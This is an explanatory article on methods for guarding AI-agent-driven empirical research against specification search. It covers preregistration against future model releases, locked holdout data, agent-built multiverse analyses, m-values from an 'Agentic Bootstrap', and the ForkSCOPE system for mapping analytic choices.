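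Ordinary preregistration doesn't solve this, because a researcher can tune prompts on any released model before filing the plan. In June 2026, Thomas and colleagues proposed using a model that hasn't been released yet. The researcher develops the prompt, settings and statistical test on current models, then registers them along with a rule for which future models qualify. When a company releases the first qualifying model, the researcher runs the registered analysis on it. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. It might specify the model families, a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score, and what happens if too many of the model's answers are unusable.

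Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. Public chatbots did not exist yet, so the correct share of AI reviews was presumably zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. There had been no diet programme, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

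They ran 11 configurations, which differed in wording, examples, temperature and batching, on 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026. They counted a configuration as a hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. On the next usable model released, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed on the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) failed on the diaries.

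Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering their plan on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced hacks on the previous model, GPT-5.4, and only one of them still did so on Grok 4.20. For someone registering on a random date, the median wait for a qualifying model is about ten days. When they added real differences to the diary data, measurements with the next model confirmed those differences about as often as repeat measurements with the same model did.

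The diary results provide little evidence about strong hacks, because the 53% threshold is low. A judge who flipped a coin for each of the 100 pairs would reach it about 31% of the time, and a result would be significant in a one-sided test only at 59%. Of the 184 usable results in the diary table, 24% reached 53% and only two reached 59%. Configurations that had worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, hardly more often than any other configuration. Searching therefore gained the researcher almost nothing, which is what the protocol is supposed to achieve. On the reviews, hacks worked on the next model 26% of the time, compared with 12% for all usable results, so some of the tuning transferred.

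A researcher could still register many configurations in secret and report whichever one works. If each has a 27% chance of working, five independent registrations give an 80% chance of at least one success. Thomas and colleagues reply that all preregistration has this problem, and that registries already limit it by blocking near-duplicate plans or making plans public after an embargo. They add that waiting for a newer model without committing to a plan isn't enough, because at least one of the 11 configurations produced a hack on four of the six models released after their registration.

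The protocol protects against errors in labelling, but not against chance patterns in the texts. If the sampled diaries happen to record fewer calories on the second day, every accurate model will find that difference, including one released after the plan. As models become more accurate, their labels will agree more closely, so a new model will provide a less independent test.

### Locking away part of the data

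When the data already exist, a researcher can lock some of them away from the agent. The agent explores the rest, settles on one analysis and hands over its code. Somebody then runs the code once on the locked data, and only this result counts as a test. The test's false-positive rate stays at 5% even if the agent tried thousands of specifications on the open data.

This reduces statistical power. The table shows a study that would have 80% power if the researcher fixed the analysis in advance and used all the data.

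| Share of the data used for the final test | Power of the final test |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 70% | 65% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 30% | 34% |

If half the data were locked, the researcher would need twice as much data to get back to 80% power. The replay correction by Gunsilius and colleagues reduced power by a similar amount. Locking more of the data makes the final test stronger but leaves the agent less data to learn from, so it may choose a worse analysis.

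The two parts also have to be independent. In the immigration data, the researcher would have to lock whole countries, leaving about 23 of the 46 in each half. If the researcher locked a random half of the respondents instead, both halves would contain nearly the same countries and waves, and a chance pattern among countries would appear in both. Gunsilius and colleagues likewise keep all the observations from a cluster together when they draw subsamples.

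Some studies have no data to spare for a locked holdout set. A researcher studying how one country responded to one crisis can't set aside half of the event, and a study of 40 patients with a rare disease may have too little statistical power even before the data are split. With a public dataset, the user can download the whole file, so the lock works only if someone else controls access.

A language model may also have read papers that analysed the full dataset, as some agents evidently had in the pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues. An agent that remembers which analyses worked on the full dataset has indirectly seen the locked part, however well the researcher protects the file. Data collected after the model's training avoid this problem without reducing statistical power, but the researcher has to pay for them and wait.

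### Running every defensible analysis

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the choices that the question leaves open and the defensible options for each, then runs every combination instead of picking one. Five choices with three options each give 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, specifications. As long as the list of options is fair, nobody can hide an unwelcome result by reporting a different one.

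Mapping the alternative analyses used to take more work than most research teams could manage. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to do this for 324 finance papers. The papers draw on 13 natural experiments, which are events such as a rule change that affects some firms and not others. For each paper, agents rebuilt the data where necessary, tried to reproduce the main estimate, and listed the choices behind it. The median paper had 26 choices with 215 options in total.

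An auditing agent then rated the options, discarded the invalid ones, and combined the rest across the four to eight most important choices. This produced a median of 192 specifications per paper. The auditor also fixed the method for calculating uncertainty. It did all of this before any agent had estimated an alternative, so the results could not influence the list of specifications.

For the average claim, 68% of the specifications kept the published sign, but only 25% also had p < 0.10. For 23% of the claims, no specification met both conditions. For 16% of the claims, changing one option cut the share of supporting specifications from 50% or more to 10% or less.

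This does not mean that three-quarters of the findings are false. The agents reproduced only 42% of the main estimates under the papers' own specifications. They found the original data or code for just 20 papers and had to substitute at least one data source for 77. Some failures to reproduce an estimate therefore probably reflect the agents' reconstructions. The average share of supporting specifications was 41% for the claims they reproduced and 14% for the others.

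Gao and Xiao also note that a true effect can lose significance when an option adds noise or changes what the analysis measures. They warn that if referees expect a result to survive every check, authors may report only the checks it passes.

A researcher can still be selective when choosing which options to list. Borjas and Breznau reached nearly the opposite conclusion from their critics about the same immigration result because the two sides disagreed about which models to include. Having someone other than the author write the list before anyone has seen the estimates removes the most obvious way to rig it.

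### The m-value and the Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues propose a single number for how unusual a reported result is among the alternatives. The m-value is the share of defensible analyses of the same data that give a result at least as extreme. Write *A* for a complete specification, *T*(*A*) for the result it gives on the observed data, and *t*<sub>0</sub> for the reported result. Let Π be a probability distribution over the defensible specifications that an analyst might choose. Then

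*m*(*t*<sub>0</sub>) = 2 × min{Pr[*T*(*A*) ≤ *t*<sub>0</sub>], Pr[*T*(*A*) ≥ *t*<sub>0</sub>]},

where *A* is a random draw from Π. The formula takes the smaller of the two tails and doubles it, as a two-sided p-value does. A p-value describes other datasets that chance might have produced with the analysis held fixed, whereas an m-value describes other analyses of the same dataset. If researchers reported random draws from Π, 5% of their reports would have an m-value below 0.05.

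Nobody knows Π, so Miao and colleagues estimate it with a procedure they call the Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, it worked as follows:

1. A language model wrote two personas with opposing beliefs and a neutral one. The opposing beliefs are useful here because they lead agents to analyses that a neutral agent might never try.
2. Twenty agents per persona, running Sonnet 4.6, each fitted about 100 models. The log kept every specification, including those the agents would not have reported.
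3. Other agents critiqued and revised the specifications and discarded those with serious errors. Of the roughly 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed.
4. The results of these 4,392 specifications became the reference distribution, which serves as the estimate of Π.
5. For each reported result, Miao and colleagues counted the specifications at or beyond it in each direction, took the smaller share and doubled it.

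The reference distribution cost about $100 and can be used to judge any number of reports on the same question. Of the 4,392 estimates, 71% were negative. The middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so defensible analyses of these data can produce either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of the effect estimates spanned 0.040, about 2.8 times the width of the average specification's 95% confidence interval (0.014), which is the uncertainty a typical paper would report.

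Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications reported by 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8% had one below 0.01. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05. Significant results are more likely to lie in the tails anyway, so this figure should be compared with the 16.7% share among the agents' own significant specifications, not with 5%. The human share was 2.4 times as high.

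Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it could also come from faulty statistics. They screened the agents' specifications for serious errors but kept every human specification from these teams that had a usable z-statistic. A team that treated thousands of respondents in one country as independent evidence about immigration would get far too small a standard error, and so an extreme z-statistic, even if it ran only one analysis. One human result had a z-statistic of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03. Screening the human specifications in the same way would show how much of the excess remains.

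### An example with 20 specifications

Suppose agents produce 20 defensible analyses of whether a training course raises monthly earnings. In order, the estimates in dollars are:

−14, −9, −6, −3, −1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 15, 18, 21, 24, 29, 36, 52

A paper reports a gain of $36. Of the 20 estimates, 19 (95%) are at or below $36 and two (10%) are at or above it. The m-value is twice the smaller share, or 0.20. If the paper had reported $52, the smaller share would have been 5% and the m-value 0.10. That is the lowest m-value possible with 20 estimates, which is too few to place any of them in the most extreme 5%.

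The standard error of an estimated m-value is about 2√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*K*), where *q* is the smaller share and *K* is the number of independent specifications. For the $36 result this is 2√(0.1 × 0.9/20), or 0.13, so the m-value of 0.20 is very rough. With 4,392 independent specifications, an m-value of 0.05 would have a standard error of 0.005. The true uncertainty is larger because specifications from the same run tend to be similar. Miao and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole runs.

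Suppose the agents add ten near-copies of the analysis that gave −1, and each gives almost the same answer. Two of the 30 estimates are now at or above 36, and the m-value falls from 0.20 to 0.13, although nobody has learned anything new about the course.

*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) avoids this problem by not treating specifications as random draws or their frequencies as probabilities. One simple summary it describes is the range, here −14 to 52, which the near-copies don't change. But a single bad analysis can widen the range by any amount.

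### How far to trust an m-value

Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value depends on which analyses the agents generate, so they say researchers should always declare the reference set and publish the models, personas and prompts behind it. They also rebuilt the reference distribution with Codex running GPT-5.4. The new m-values for the human reports had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the original ones, and the two sets agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 in 93% of cases.

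The 93% agreement is high partly because most reports were not extreme under either version. If each version flagged 13.5% of the reports at random, they would still agree 77% of the time. At that flagging rate, 93% agreement means that about a quarter of the reports flagged by one version are not flagged by the other. These disagreements matter little when all 897 reports are studied together, but they matter a great deal to the author of an individual report.

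Agreement between agents also doesn't show that they cover the analyses people would run. Both versions had instructions to vary the same seven kinds of choices, and Bertran and colleagues warn that language models may share blind spots from their training data. About 20% of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents' set did not contain. In the comparison by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code also found significant positive effects much less often than the human teams did. Many positive human results would look extreme against a reference distribution like Claude Code's simply because the agent rarely produced such results.

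The typical analysis can also be the worse one. Gao and Xiao used agents to reassess ten papers from a leading management journal. For one paper, 95% of the valid specifications kept the published sign, but only 3% were also significant. Significance depended mainly on whether the standard errors reflected the level at which the treatment was assigned. The published analysis used a finer level, which the checking agent rated invalid. If most analysts made the same mistake, their standard errors would be too small, their results would make up most of the reference distribution, and the correct analysis would have the small m-value.

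An extreme estimate can be right for similar reasons. In the training example, the $52 estimate might come from the only analyst who noticed that some employers had recorded weekly instead of monthly pay. Miao and colleagues try to exclude bad analyses by admitting only specifications that pass review, but the human experts in their study often disagreed about which analyses were sound. A small m-value is a good reason to ask an author why they chose an unusual analysis, but it doesn't justify rejecting the result before they answer.

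A large m-value can mislead too. On the immigration question, any z-statistic between −5.3 and 2.9 counts as unexceptional, so two reports could reach opposite significant conclusions and both pass. A chance pattern in the sample will also look typical if most of the analyses detect it. A large m-value therefore doesn't make a p-value valid if the agent found it by searching through many analyses. That requires fresh data or a correction for how the agent chose its analysis.

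### Choices that a fixed list misses

A multiverse contains only the choices that somebody thought to vary. When Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 decisions from 207 of their red-card analyses into a list of categories, about a third did not fit. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system from September 2026 that builds such a list from the analyses themselves.

ForkSCOPE uses language models to find each decision in an analyst's code and link it to any sentence in the report that describes it. It merges decisions that do the same thing under different names into one option, then groups competing options into a fork. The model treats two options as competing if a competent analyst couldn't sensibly do both in one script. An analyst can both drop outliers and adjust for age, so those belong to different forks. The system refers unclear cases to a person.

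Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 204 of the red-card analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19 by human teams. It reduced 3,946 decisions to 777 options in 317 forks. Most forks were rare, and only 17 were both contested and present in at least a quarter of the analyses. ForkSCOPE found at least ten of the eleven main decision points in the earlier list. But 60% of the most common decision points it found were not on that list, including several that appeared in more than half of the analyses.

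The verdict was most strongly associated with the method of estimating standard errors, and also with the treatment of players with missing skin-tone ratings. Nobody assigned these choices at random, so the associations may partly reflect other choices that tend to go with them.

Written reports were a poor guide to what the analysts had done. From the reports alone, ForkSCOPE recovered about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the report, although this rate roughly doubled in one comparison when a different Claude model did the reading. A reviewer who lists the alternatives from a paper's methods section will therefore miss some of them.

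ForkSCOPE's map varies from one attempt to the next, with between about 281 and 317 forks from identical input. The differences were mostly in rare forks, since all 40 forks that appeared in more than ten analyses in one attempt reappeared in another. The analysis cost $804, about eight times as much as the reference distribution for the immigration question. Balaji and colleagues have tested the system on only one dataset.

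A good map of the alternatives can also help someone who wants a particular answer. Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict whether an immigration estimate would be positive, using only the analytic choices, the sample size and the number of countries. Given one specification with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, it would rank the positive one higher 92% of the time. ForkSCOPE's viewer shows how much each fork contributes to the variation in results but hides which options raise or lower them, so that users judge each option on its merits. This helps people who want to choose honestly, but anyone with the data and an agent could work out what the viewer hides for a few dollars.
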